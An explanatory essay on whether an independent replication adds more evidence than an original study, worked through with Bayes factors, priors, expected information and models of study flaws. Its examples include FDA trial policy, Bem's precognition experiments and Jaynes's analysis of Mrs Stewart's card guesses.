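# Does an independent replication add more evidence than the original study?

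## The question and how evidence is measured

Replication means running a study again on new data to see whether it gives the same result. Experimental scientists have long treated it as a basic check on a finding. Replication itself became a subject of research around 2015, when the Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated 100 published psychology studies. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported a significant effect, 36% had a significant effect when repeated. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026) puts the success rate across the large replication projects in the social sciences at about half. Anyone reading both a finding and its replication therefore has to decide how much to believe each one.

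In the short essay *Why is Replication so Important?*, Hanna (2012) recalled having long assumed that doubling an experiment's sample should confirm its result just as well as repeating the experiment with a new sample of the same size. The total number of participants is the same either way, so it is not obvious why splitting them into two batches should matter. Hanna came to think the assumption was mistaken, but it is more defensible than it looks.

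The same question now divides drug regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally asked for two convincing trials before approving a drug, although since 1997 it has been legally allowed to accept one trial with supporting evidence. In December 2025 its commissioner, Martin Makary, told STAT News that "you can achieve the same statistical power with one trial" as with two, provided the design is right, as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *This Week at FDA*. Two months later Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's default. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of studies behind a new drug had already been one from 2017.

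### Original studies and replications

Suppose a team finds that people who nap after learning a list of words recall more of the words. If nobody has reported this before, theirs is the original study, the first to report a given finding. A replication is a later study that tests the same claim on new data. (Rerunning the team's analysis on the team's own data is a different check, which the literature calls reproducibility.)

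A direct replication repeats the original procedure with new volunteers, using the same word list and the same length of nap. A conceptual replication tests the claim with a different procedure, for instance by checking whether a nap helps people remember a route through a building. Holzmeister and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but acknowledge that even a small change in design can make it unclear which label applies.

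A replication is independent when its people, and its materials or equipment, do not share the original's likely sources of error. For example, a nap study run in another city with its own word lists and scoring would be independent, but not if it used the original team's scoring program and that program had a bug, even if every volunteer were new. This kind of independence supports the statistical independence that the arithmetic below assumes, which means that if we knew whether the claim was true, the result of one study would not help us predict the result of the other.

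### Odds, Bayes factors and weight

The prior probability of a claim is how likely it is before a given result comes in, and the posterior probability is how likely it is afterwards. Odds are easier to calculate with. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a claim with a 10% prior has prior odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are if the claim is true than if it is false; when both hypotheses are exact, statisticians also call it the likelihood ratio. The rule for updating is then a single multiplication:

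posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

If the result of a nap study is 16 times as probable when naps help as when they don't, prior odds of 1 to 9 that naps help become posterior odds of 16 to 9, a probability of 64%.

Evidential weight is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The Bayes factors of independent results multiply, so their weights add. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and a Bayes factor of 16 has a weight of 4 bits. Good's *Weight of Evidence* traces the practical use of this idea to Alan Turing's codebreaking in 1941. Turing's unit, the deciban, corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5/4. Good thought this was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that people can notice, which would make a factor of 16 about 12 noticeable steps.

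Three further quantities describe the study itself. The effect size is how large the measured difference or association is. If nappers recall 12 words on average, the others recall 10, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 4 words, the effect is half a standard deviation, written d = 0.5. The false-positive rate is the chance that a sound study reports an effect when there is none. At the usual 5%, if naps did nothing, five in every hundred sound nap studies would still report an effect. Power is the chance that a sound study detects an effect of a stated size. With about fifty people in each group and a one-sided test at the 5% level, a nap study has 80% power to detect d = 0.5.

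### The benchmark: two sound studies

Power and the false-positive rate are enough to give a Bayes factor for the bare news that a study "worked". A positive result has probability 0.80 if the effect is real and 0.05 if it is not, so

Bayes factor = power / false-positive rate = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) calls this quantity the rejection ratio and recommends that researchers state it when they present a design. It also points out that power still matters once a result is significant, contrary to a common intuition. A positive result from a study with 25% power has a Bayes factor of only 5.

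If a second team runs an identical, independent study and it is also positive, its Bayes factor is also 16. The two factors multiply to 256, which is the same as adding two weights of 4 bits to get 8. The probability of the claim rises from 10% to 64% after one study and to about 97% after both. Swapping the order of the studies changes none of these numbers, because each study contributes the same factor. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) gives a general formula for any number of positive results among identical studies. For two out of two, it reduces to the same calculation, in which the probability that both succeed is 0.64 if the effect is real and 0.0025 if it is not, a ratio of 256.

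The figure of 16 applies when a reader knows only that a result was significant. A reader who knows the exact p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, can measure the evidence more precisely and will often find it weaker. Bayarri and colleagues give an upper limit on the Bayes factor for a given p, 1/(−e p ln p), under reasonable assumptions about the alternative. The limit is about 2.5 at p = 0.05 and about 14 at p = 0.005. Two studies of identical design can therefore provide quite different amounts of evidence by chance alone, regardless of which came first. In *A simulation study of the strength of evidence*, van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2017) simulated pairs of trials that both reached p < 0.05 and found that the Bayes factors varied widely.

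One study with about a hundred people per group does slightly better than two studies with about fifty per group when both options have the same false-positive rate. If each smaller study uses a 5% threshold, the false-positive rate for two positive results is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance that both are positive if the effect is real is 64%, which gives a Bayes factor of 256. At a threshold of 0.0025, the large study has 76% power, and a positive result has a Bayes factor of about 304. At a 5% threshold, its power rises to 97%, but the Bayes factor falls to about 19 because false positives are 20 times as likely.

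Held (2023), in *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule*, explains that when two trials have the same size and the same true effect, the sum of their test statistics contains all the information they hold about that effect, so a test on the pooled data is the best available. Held still objects to pooling as a test of replicability, because one very strong trial can make the pooled result convincing even when the other trial is unconvincing or points the wrong way.

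The FDA's numbers follow the same pattern. Prasad and Makary put the chance of a false positive for an inert drug at 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two. A single trial could match the lower figure if the agency set a strict enough threshold. Makary's remark about equal power is correct, but power is only the numerator of the ratio. A large trial judged at the ordinary threshold still has the higher false-positive rate, and the case for the new default depends on biological and other evidence to make up the difference.

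So if everything is sound, Hanna's first intuition holds, and a replication has no advantage over an equal amount of data collected at the start.

### What "adds more" can mean

"Adds more evidence" can refer to any of three quantities. The first is the Bayes factor, or equivalently the weight of evidence. The second is the change in the claim's probability, in percentage points. The third is the information a study is expected to yield before its result is known, which is what matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for it. For the two benchmark studies and a claim that starts at 10% probability, the three measures give different answers about which study adds more.

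| Measure | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor of a positive result | 16 | 16 |
| Change in probability after a positive result | 54 points (10% to 64%) | 33 points (64% to 97%) |
| Information expected beforehand | 0.21 bits | 0.43 bits |

The Bayes factors tie. The original moves the probability further. The replication has about twice the expected information.

The last row shows how much uncertainty about the claim a study will remove on average, measured in bits, where a 50/50 question holds one bit. The original study's result was fairly predictable. With the claim at a 10% probability, there was an 87.5% chance of a negative result, which would only have confirmed what most people thought. After the original succeeds, the claim's probability is 64% and the replication has a 53% chance of success. Either outcome would remove much of the remaining uncertainty. Holzmeister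 and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the Reproducibility Project, a successful replication raised the median probability of a hypothesis from 56% to 98%, while a failed one lowered it to 6%.

Good objected to measuring evidence by the change in probability. Shifts from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are both gains of a quarter, but the second makes a claim certain, which no finite amount of evidence can do. The change in probability depends on how probable the claim already was as well as on the strength of the result. It is a fair way to judge which study changed people's minds, but not which study was stronger.

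Good credits Turing with the theorem that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative, so new evidence helps on average. A negative result from a benchmark study has a Bayes factor of 0.20/0.95, about 0.21, or 2.2 bits against the claim. Averaged over positive and negative results, such a study gives about 2.7 bits for the claim if it is true and 1.9 bits against it if it is false. These two figures are the same for the original and the replication. The table shows a difference only because a reader does not know whether the claim is true, and is less sure either way at a probability of 64% than at 10%.

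### Where people stand

The view that a replication counts for more is widely held in the reform movement. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* reports that independent replication is generally seen as "the litmus test for any finding". Sikorski and Andreoletti (2023), in *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, give a reason for this view. They argue that replicators' studies are more likely to be sound because replicators more often preregister, putting their hypothesis, sample and analysis on public record before seeing the data. This argument is about quality, so it would apply equally to a preregistered original study.

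Others accept this and conclude that order is irrelevant. Good advised people to imagine that the evidence had arrived in a different order, and the statistician Andrew Gelman has recommended the same exercise for replications, calling it the time-reversal heuristic. Without such help, readers let the order influence them. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* tested whether people cling to a small first study when a larger one contradicts it, and found that undergraduates and academics both leaned towards whichever study they had read last. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) warn, based on their mathematical model of research, that whatever makes a field's first findings unreliable also makes its replications unreliable.

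One argument for the original study is that it introduces a new idea. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, a published debate, Shiffrin and Wagenmakers disagree over whether unlikely results should be published before there is strong evidence for them. Shiffrin thinks the danger is exaggerated, because scientists ignore most such papers and learn something by following up the few that seem important. Wagenmakers fears that the literature will contain so many false findings that nobody can tell which to follow up. Shiffrin's point is about the value of presenting a new idea to other scientists. A Bayes factor does not measure that value, because it compares hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. We can therefore give the original study full credit for the idea without giving its data extra weight.

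Several philosophers think the answer depends on the claim being tested. As Sikorski and Andreoletti recount, John Norton finds no universal principle behind replication and points to repeated positive results on healing by prayer that persuaded few scientists. Sabina Leonelli thinks direct replication is useful mainly where methods are standardised and conditions are well controlled. Uljana Feest holds that a direct replication can rule out random error but will repeat any systematic error in the design. Sikorski and Andreoletti reply that a replication is always of some use. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a replication can be of some use in every case but very little in a particular one.

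### What the benchmark assumes

The tie between the two benchmark studies depends on three conditions. First, neither study contains a flaw, meaning an error, bias or fraud that can produce a positive result whether or not the claim is true. Second, there has been no selection, meaning nobody reported these results or chose these analyses because of what they showed. Third, the studies share no source of error. Moonesinghe and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out selective reporting, and that even modest bias can sharply reduce the probability that a finding is true.

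Real studies violate all three conditions, usually to different degrees in the original and the replication. The possibility of a flaw limits how much evidence any single study can provide, however large its sample. Selection tends to affect the original more, because original studies are often published for their striking positive results. Errors shared by both studies reduce the evidence the second one adds, because part of what it seems to confirm may be the first study's mistake.

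## Start with how likely the claim was before either study

Even if both studies are sound, the replication can change our beliefs more or less than the original did, depending on how likely the claim was at the start. For example, the claim that a single nap after learning a word list still improves recall a year later might have a prior of 1%. One positive result from a benchmark study, with a Bayes factor of 16, raises its probability to about 14%, and a second such result raises it to 72%. The claim that nappers recall more words the same evening might start at 50%. Two positive results of the same strength raise it to 94% and then to 99.6%.

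For the long shot, the original study adds 13 percentage points and the replication adds 58. For the safer claim, the original adds 44 points and the replication adds 5. The weight of evidence is 4 bits in all four cases.

### The 50% rule

A little algebra shows where the balance tips. Let K be the Bayes factor of each study and m the odds on the claim after the first positive result. The odds were m/K before that result and will be mK after a second one. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o), so the two gains in probability are

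first study: m/(1 + m) − m/(K + m) = m(K − 1) / [(1 + m)(K + m)]

second study: mK/(1 + mK) − m/(1 + m) = m(K − 1) / [(1 + m)(1 + mK)]

The second gain divided by the first is (K + m)/(1 + mK). When K is above 1, this ratio is greater than 1 exactly when m is less than 1. A second positive result therefore adds more probability than the first whenever the first leaves the claim below 50%. This requires a prior below 1/(1 + K), which is 1/17, or about 6%, for the benchmark studies. A claim with exactly that prior goes from 5.9% to 50% to 94.1%, gaining 44 points each time.

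*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) derives the same threshold for a different purpose. If the hypotheses that a field tests have a prior below 1/(1 + K), most of its positive results are false. These are the same fields in which a successful replication adds more than the original study. Low power raises the threshold, so more fields fall below it. With 35% power, Pollanen's estimate for psychology before its recent reforms, K is only 7 and the threshold is 12.5%.

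At a 5% threshold, K cannot exceed 20 however large the original study is, so knowing only that one study was significant cannot raise a claim with a 10% prior above 69%. By Pollanen's formula, raising a claim from 1% to 95% takes three positive benchmark studies, counting the original. A much stricter threshold can achieve this with one study. Geneticists who scan the whole genome use a threshold of 0.00000005, which gives a K of 16 million at 80% power.

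### What a study can be expected to teach

The expected information, which matters most to a funder, is the uncertainty about a study's outcome, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew whether the claim was true. For a yes-or-no event with probability x, the uncertainty in bits is h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). For a benchmark study,

expected information = h(q) − [p × h(0.80) + (1 − p) × h(0.05)]

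where p is the current probability of the claim and q = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) is the chance of a positive result. At a 1% prior, q is just under 6% and the expected information is about 0.03 bits. After a positive original has raised the claim to 14%, q is 15% and one more study has an expected information of 0.27 bits, ten times as much.

If the claim starts at a probability of 1%, the first result is again predictable. It has a 94% chance of being negative, which would only lower the probability to 0.2%. A positive result would raise the probability to 14%. From there, a second positive result would make the claim probable, and a negative one would lower its probability to about 3%. We can expect to learn most from a test when we are very unsure whether the claim is true. For the benchmark design, the expected information peaks at 0.48 bits, when the claim's probability is about 47%. It falls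 at higher probabilities because we are increasingly confident that the claim is true.

| Prior | After one positive | After two positives | Gain from original | Gain from replication | Information expected from original | Information expected from replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 13 points | 58 points | 0.03 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 5.9% | 50% | 94% | 44 points | 44 points | 0.14 bits | 0.48 bits |
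| 20% | 80% | 98.5% | 60 points | 18 points | 0.35 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 44 points | 5 points | 0.48 bits | 0.11 bits |

After a positive original, the replication has more expected information than the original had if the prior was below about 18%. But for priors between 6% and 18%, the original still moves the probability further. The nap claim, with a 10% prior, falls in this range.

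### From single claims to whole fields

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to entire fields. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, α the false-positive rate and β the chance of missing a real effect, so that power is 1 − β. The share of positive findings that are true, known as the positive predictive value or PPV, is

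PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

This is the odds rule in different notation, with R as the prior odds and (1 − β)/α as the Bayes factor.

Ioannidis's example is a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten have a real one. R is then 1 in 10,000. With 60% power the Bayes factor is 12, so a variant that just reaches significance still has only a 0.12% chance of having a real link. If we multiply the odds by 12 again for each further positive result, the chance rises to 1.4% after the second, 15% after the third and 67% after the fourth. For a claim this unlikely, the fourth result raises the probability by more than the original study and the first two replications combined.

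That sequence assumes that every attempt succeeds. When at least r out of n studies are positive, the general formula from Moonesinghe and colleagues is

PPV = R × B(1 − β, r, n) / [R × B(1 − β, r, n) + B(α, r, n)]

Here B(p, r, n) is the chance of at least r successes in n attempts that each succeed with probability p. Suppose R is 0.1, a prior probability of about 9%, and ten teams each run a study with 80% power. If at least three get a positive result, the claim has a 90% probability of being true. If the studies have only 20% power, that probability is 74%.

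If we know only that at least one of the ten high-powered studies was positive, the same formula gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. That rises to 54% if we know that at least two were positive. If only one team had tried, a single positive result would have brought the claim to 62%. A positive result from at least one of ten teams is much weaker evidence, because ten teams have a 40% chance of getting at least one even if the claim is false. This is why Ioannidis expects isolated findings in crowded fields to be less reliable. Early genetics fits the pattern. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

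The formula has been less controversial than the title of Ioannidis's paper. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called the argument for the title partly circular because its model prevents any study from providing more than modest evidence. In a reply with the same main title, Ioannidis (2007) said that any p-value can be used as α in the equations, and that credibility in the examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%. A reader can accept the formula and still doubt the title's claim, which depends on the priors, thresholds and levels of bias used in the formula.

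More recently, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) objected to treating claims as simply true or false. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, they argue that effects are rarely exactly zero, and that the chance of a significant result varies continuously from study to study. They fitted a model to about 180,000 studies in 16 datasets, from medicine to political science, and adjusted for publication bias. For a result that had only just reached significance, they estimated a 30% to 44% chance that an identical study would also be significant in the same direction, and an 85% to 97% chance that the original result was in the right direction, depending on the dataset.

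The 50% rule still holds despite this objection, but we have to say which claim we mean. Someone with no opinion might give a 50% chance that naps help rather than hurt, and one sound study would then resolve most of the uncertainty. The claim that naps help by at least half a standard deviation would start with a lower probability, so the first study would leave more uncertainty for a replication to resolve.

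### Estimating the prior

One way to estimate a prior is to ask how often similar hypotheses have turned out to be true. Pollanen suggests about 30% for clinical trials that follow encouraging mid-stage results, 5% to 15% for exploratory experiments in social psychology, and 1 in 100,000 for genome-wide scans. These figures are rough because nobody can observe such rates directly.

Researchers can instead work backwards from replication rates. If a share s of positive findings replicates and the replications have power w, the share of positive findings that were true is (s − α)/(w − α). Pollanen takes the 36% success rate of the Reproducibility Project, assumes 75% power for the replications and gets 44%. Dividing the corresponding odds by the original studies' Bayes factor of 7 gives a prior of about 10%.

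The answer depends on the assumptions. The project's report, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* by the Open Science Collaboration (2015), gave the replications' average power as 92%, assuming the original effect sizes were correct. With that figure, the share of true findings falls to 36% and the prior to about 7%. Pollanen also shows that a 15% prior with weaker original studies would predict nearly the same replication rate.

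Another method is to count how often replications reverse the direction of the original result. If an effect does not exist, half of all replications should do so by chance. Wilson and Wixted (2018) used the frequency of these reversals to estimate how often social psychologists test effects that do not exist, according to Replication Index, a blog on research credibility. If real effects seldom reverse, the share of original findings that reported a nonexistent effect is roughly twice the reversal rate.

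People can forecast whether a single finding will replicate. A forecast made after the original study already takes that study's result into account, so it should not be used as a prior. But we can use it to calculate the probability that the 50% rule requires. If a claim has a 50% chance of being true, a replication with 80% power has a 42.5% chance of a positive result. If a well-calibrated prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome, gives such a replication less than a 42.5% chance of success, a success will add more probability than an equally strong original did.

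These forecasts are informative but far from perfect. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, one group assessed 3,000 papers through surveys and prediction markets, and another assessed them through structured discussion. When researchers checked the forecasts against 37 replications, the markets had classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%. Either method would rank a finding that replicated above one that did not about 76% of the time.

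The forecasts were part of SCORE, a research programme on the credibility of social science. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the programme also tried three automated methods and that none was consistently effective. Automated forecasts have since improved. The Center for Open Science launched a public competition in 2025. No team in the first round beat a forecaster who gives every claim a 50% chance, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. In the second round, all fifteen teams had at least one model that did. The median rate of correct ranking rose from 53% to 66%, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

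Forecasters' predictions partly reflect how strong the original evidence was. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates the chance of replication from the original p-value alone and gets a lower average squared error than prediction markets. Its estimate for a replication of the same size is about 25% if the original only just reached significance and 40% if it had p = 0.01. A reader who starts with a forecast and then lowers it for a weak p-value may therefore count the same weakness twice.

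Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. In Transparent Replications, a project that repeats psychology studies, 10 of the first 12 studies replicated completely or mostly, while experts had expected a replication rate of 55%. Twelve studies are too few to say how general this error is.

### Do surprising findings replicate less often?

If surprising findings were less likely to be true beforehand, they should fail to replicate more often. The Reproducibility Project provides the main direct test. Its 270 contributors repeated studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals, used the original materials where they could, and registered their plans in advance. Among the 97 studies whose original result was positive, effects rated as more surprising were less likely to produce a significant replication, with a rank correlation of −0.24. The original p-value predicted replication somewhat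 better, with a correlation of −0.33.

This is fairly weak evidence. The project examined 13 characteristics of the studies and replications, so one or two moderate correlations could arise by chance. The more surprising findings may also have differed in other ways, such as their field. Only 25% of the social psychology findings replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology, and the social psychology studies had weaker original evidence.

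A later analysis that appears to use the same ratings shows how uncertain this is. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, each one-unit rise in surprise was associated with roughly half the odds of replication, and the 95% interval excluded zero, but the Bayes factor of 1/1.58 slightly favoured no relationship. The paper cites other work in which findings that people thought unlikely replicated less often, and the success of human forecasters is indirect support. It is less clear whether the pattern holds outside the social sciences, and *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* left that question for future research.

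Such a pattern is expected arithmetically, because with equal Bayes factors a lower prior always means a lower posterior. The data are more useful for judging whether people can recognise a low prior.

### Bem's precognition experiments

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with about 950 participants in total, as evidence that future events can influence people in the present. In the ninth, participants saw a list of words and recalled as many as they could. After the recall test, a computer picked half of the words at random for them to practise. Bem reported that they had recalled more of the words they later practised than of the others.

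Steven Novella of Science-Based Medicine describes the replications that followed. Ritchie, Wiseman and French repeated the ninth experiment three times and found no effect. Galak, LeBoeuf, Nelson and Simmons then ran seven replications of the eighth and ninth experiments with 3,289 participants. Six found no effect, one had a slightly significant result, and the combined data showed no effect.

*Replications in Comparative Cognition* argues that the clearest sign that Bem's effect would not replicate was its implausibility. But a low prior doesn't fully explain why sceptics were unmoved. Suppose they gave precognition one chance in a million. Five positive results, each with a Bayes factor of 16, have a combined Bayes factor of just over a million, which would bring the claim to even odds. Nine would make it almost certain. To remain sceptical, they had to believe that Bem's experiments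 were much weaker evidence than nine results of that strength.

There were good reasons to doubt Bem's finding. Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods and found too little evidence to reject the hypothesis of no effect. Bem replied that they had set the prior probability of an effect absurdly low. Novella answers that the prior does not matter here, because the analysis showed that the data should barely change anyone's probability. Bem had also looked at the results as they came in, and a flaw like that could explain any surprising finding even if there were no real effect.

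How much the failed replications added depends on how likely a reader already thought Bem's claim was. If each replication had 80% power, a negative result multiplied the odds that the claim was true by about 0.21, so the three by Ritchie's team together divided them by about 107. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely after reading Bem should have dropped to 0.9%. For a reader who started at one in a million, the probability would fall to about one in a hundred million, which makes no practical difference. The replications were worth running because some people thought Bem might be right.

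### Can a prior protect orthodoxy?

Bem's complaint raises the more general worry that two people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different priors. A defender of the established view can always claim that the new idea was very unlikely. Ioannidis accepts that estimates of the prior are quite subjective, but thinks they are still useful for interpreting research.

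Researchers can avoid choosing a prior by reporting the lowest prior at which their evidence makes the claim at least 50% likely. That prior is 5.9% after one positive benchmark study, 0.39% after two, and 0.024% after three. Disagreement also shrinks as positive results accumulate. After one positive result, the reader who started at 1% is at 14% and the reader who started at 50% is at 94%. After three, they are at 98% and almost 100%.

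The worry is justified for extreme priors. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, and a prior of one in a hundred billion billion would need 17 positive benchmark studies to reach even odds. Anyone who gives a prior this extreme should have very strong reasons for it, not just a vague feeling that the claim is odd.

A low prior is also a poor reason to stop others from seeing a result, though even Shiffrin, who is more permissive than Wagenmakers in their debate, makes an exception for reports with immediate consequences for society. In Bem's case, publication did not favour orthodoxy. The journal that published his experiments declined the failed replications by Ritchie's team because it did not publish replications, although it later accepted the paper by Galak's team. *How to Fix Science*, a LessWrong post, notes that such a policy makes sense for a journal because bold new claims attract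 more citations.

The objection is strongest when people count implausibility twice. A sceptic may give a claim a low prior, then decide that each positive replication must be flawed because the claim is so implausible. If nothing limits the second step, no number of successful replications will persuade them. One safeguard is to say in advance what evidence would change one's mind. Novella does this for psychic phenomena, asking for sound methods, a statistically significant result, an effect clearly larger than the noise and consistent independent replication, all together.

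## Allow for the chance that a study is flawed

A sceptic who suspects that a positive result comes from a flaw can put a number on that suspicion. Suppose a nap study has a probability f of containing a flaw, such as a bug in the scoring program that gives nappers extra points. A flawed study reports an effect with probability b, whether or not naps help. The Bayes factor of a positive result is then

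[(1 − f) × power + f × b] / [(1 − f) × false-positive rate + f × b]

The top line is the chance of a positive result if the claim is true, and the bottom line is the chance if it is false. Flaws add the same amount, f × b, to both lines, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

If f is 0.2 and b is 0.5, then out of 100 studies with the benchmark's 80% power and 5% false-positive rate, 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. If naps help, 64 of the sound studies and 10 of the flawed ones report an effect, 74 in all. If naps do nothing, 4 of the sound studies and 10 of the flawed ones report an effect, 14 in all. A reported effect therefore has a Bayes factor of 74/14, or about 5.3, instead of 16, and its weight falls from 4 bits to 2.4.

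### A larger sample or a second study

A bigger sample helps only with the sound part of the formula. As the sample grows without limit, power approaches 100%, and the researchers can tighten their threshold until chance almost never produces a false positive. The Bayes factor then approaches

[(1 − f) + f × b] / (f × b) = 1 + (1 − f)/(f × b)

which is 9 for these values of f and b. A single study cannot pass this ceiling, however many people take part. If the researchers keep the 5% threshold, the limit is even lower, at 6.4.

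Adding a second study can take the total evidence past this limit. If flaws occur independently in two benchmark studies, their Bayes factors still multiply, giving a combined Bayes factor of about 28 (5.3 × 5.3).

| Design | Bayes factor if all studies are sound | Bayes factor with f = 0.2, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One study, about 50 people per group | 16 | 5.3 |
| One study, about 100 per group, threshold 0.0025 | 304 | 6.9 |
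| One study of unlimited size | no limit | 9 |
| Two independent studies, about 50 per group each | 256 | 28 |

This explains why doubling the sample is not as good as running the experiment again. If the studies are sound, the single large study is slightly better. But if naps do nothing, the large study still has about a 10% chance of a positive result, nearly all of it due to possible flaws. The chance that both smaller studies give a false positive is 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%. At these thresholds, and with b at 0.5, the large study is better only if the risk of a flaw is below about 1 in 1,000.

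Hanna reached a similar conclusion by considering one kind of flaw, arguing that a replication fixes, before the data come in, choices that the original team could make after seeing its data. The broader argument also applies when both teams fixed every choice in advance, because either could still have a faulty scoring program. If both teams use the same program, and a bug in it affects both studies in the same way, two positive results have a Bayes factor of only 6.

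The same arithmetic weakens the case for relying on one drug trial. Prasad and Makary's false-positive figures apply only to sound trials. If each trial has a 1% chance of a flaw that produces a positive result half the time, the false-positive rate for two independent trials rises from 6 in 10,000 to only 9. For a single trial with a significance threshold strict enough to start at the same rate, it rises to 56.

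Statisticians have long pointed out that random error in measurement shrinks as data accumulate, but systematic error, which pushes every measurement the same way, does not. *The Replication Crisis* (2013), an online essay, quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes's fable about the height of the Emperor of China. If a billion people each know his height to within a metre, the usual formula implies that averaging their guesses gives it to within about 0.03 millimetres. But almost none of them have ever seen the Emperor, so the average reflects only folklore about his height.

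The essay also quotes Robert Schlaifer's 1959 analysis of the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which predicted that Alf Landon would win 54.5% of the US popular vote. He won 36.7%. More than two million people had returned ballots, but the magazine had found them through lists of telephone and car owners. Schlaifer thought earlier polls should have led anyone to expect a bias of at least about one percentage point. On that assumption, a hundredth of the sample would have given a total uncertainty of 1.05 points, and the full sample reduced it only to 1 point.

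A larger sample can even make a positive result less convincing. If the scoring bug credits every napper with an extra word, a small study may miss the difference, but a huge one will almost certainly report it as an effect. So b rises towards 1 as the sample grows, and the ceiling falls from 9 to 5, slightly less than the 5.3 from the modest study.

### When the replication weighs more

The formula doesn't depend on which study came first, so two studies with equal and independent risks of a flaw still provide equal evidence, 2.4 bits each in our example. The replication provides more only if its risk is lower. If its f is 0.05 instead of 0.2, its Bayes factor is about 10.8, or 3.4 bits, and an original study with the same f would have the same Bayes factor.

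It is easy to conclude otherwise, because a surprising original often looks much more suspect than a replication that nobody has run yet. Take the claim that one nap still improves recall a year later, with its prior of 1%, and imagine 10,000 claims like it, each with one study. This is where the positive results would come from:

| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound studies | 64 | 396 | 460 |
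| Flawed studies | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| All positive results | 74 | 1,386 | 1,460 |

A positive result raises the probability that the study is flawed from 20% to about 68% (1,000 out of 1,460). The claim is about 5% likely to be true (74 out of 1,460), compared with 14% when we assumed the study was sound. If the claim starts at 50% instead, a positive result raises the probability of a flaw only from 20% to 23%, and the claim becomes 84% likely to be true.

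So the original is 68% likely to be flawed, and a replication planned for next month is 20% likely to be. Comparing these figures is unfair to the original, because we know its result but not the replication's. If the replication is also positive, the probability that the claim is true rises to 22%, and each study is then 59% likely to be flawed. The positive replication makes the original more credible, but is itself more suspect than before because it supports an unlikely claim. The combined factor of 28 already includes both changes, so we should not give the replication extra weight for making the original more credible.

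Setting f higher because the claim is odd would count its implausibility twice, since the low prior alone raises the probability of a flaw to 68% in this calculation.

### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

Jaynes applied this reasoning to much stronger data in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of the textbook chapter "Queer uses for probability theory". In experiments reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to guess which card another person had picked, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Over 37,100 guesses, chance alone should have given about 7,420 hits, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410 hits, a success rate of about 25%.

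That is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected score. The LessWrong post *miracles and why not to believe them* gives the probability of this result under chance as about 3.15 × 10⁻¹³⁹. If telepathy raised Stewart's success rate to exactly the observed figure, the same result would have a probability of about 0.5%. The Bayes factor for telepathy over chance is therefore about 10¹³⁶, enough to overwhelm any reasonable prior.

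Jaynes still did not believe it, because telepathy and chance are not the only possible explanations. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have left out bad days or invented the data. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the innocent mistakes, and thought that a reader could come up with about a hundred of them. If they could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, then

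probability of telepathy ≈ prior of telepathy / (prior of telepathy + total prior of deception)

The huge number has disappeared. It rules out chance, but it cannot separate telepathy from a trick that gives the same score.

Jaynes's prior for extrasensory perception was about one in ten billion. If we give deception a prior of one in a thousand, the report raises that probability to about one in ten million and makes deception almost certain. This is the flaw model with a practically unlimited sample and a ceiling of about 1,000. Another million guesses under the same conditions would change almost nothing, and a higher score would only make chance an even worse explanation.

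Jaynes concluded that "this kind of experiment" could never be convincing, which is right about a single experiment but too strong if others can repeat it independently. If each result multiplied the odds of telepathy by 1,000, three would raise its probability to about 9% and a fourth would raise it to 99%. This assumes that a mistake or trick in one experiment doesn't change the chance of one in another. The history gives little reason to expect such a series. Critics later accused Soal of fabricating data, and Jaynes cites further evidence for the deception hypothesis.

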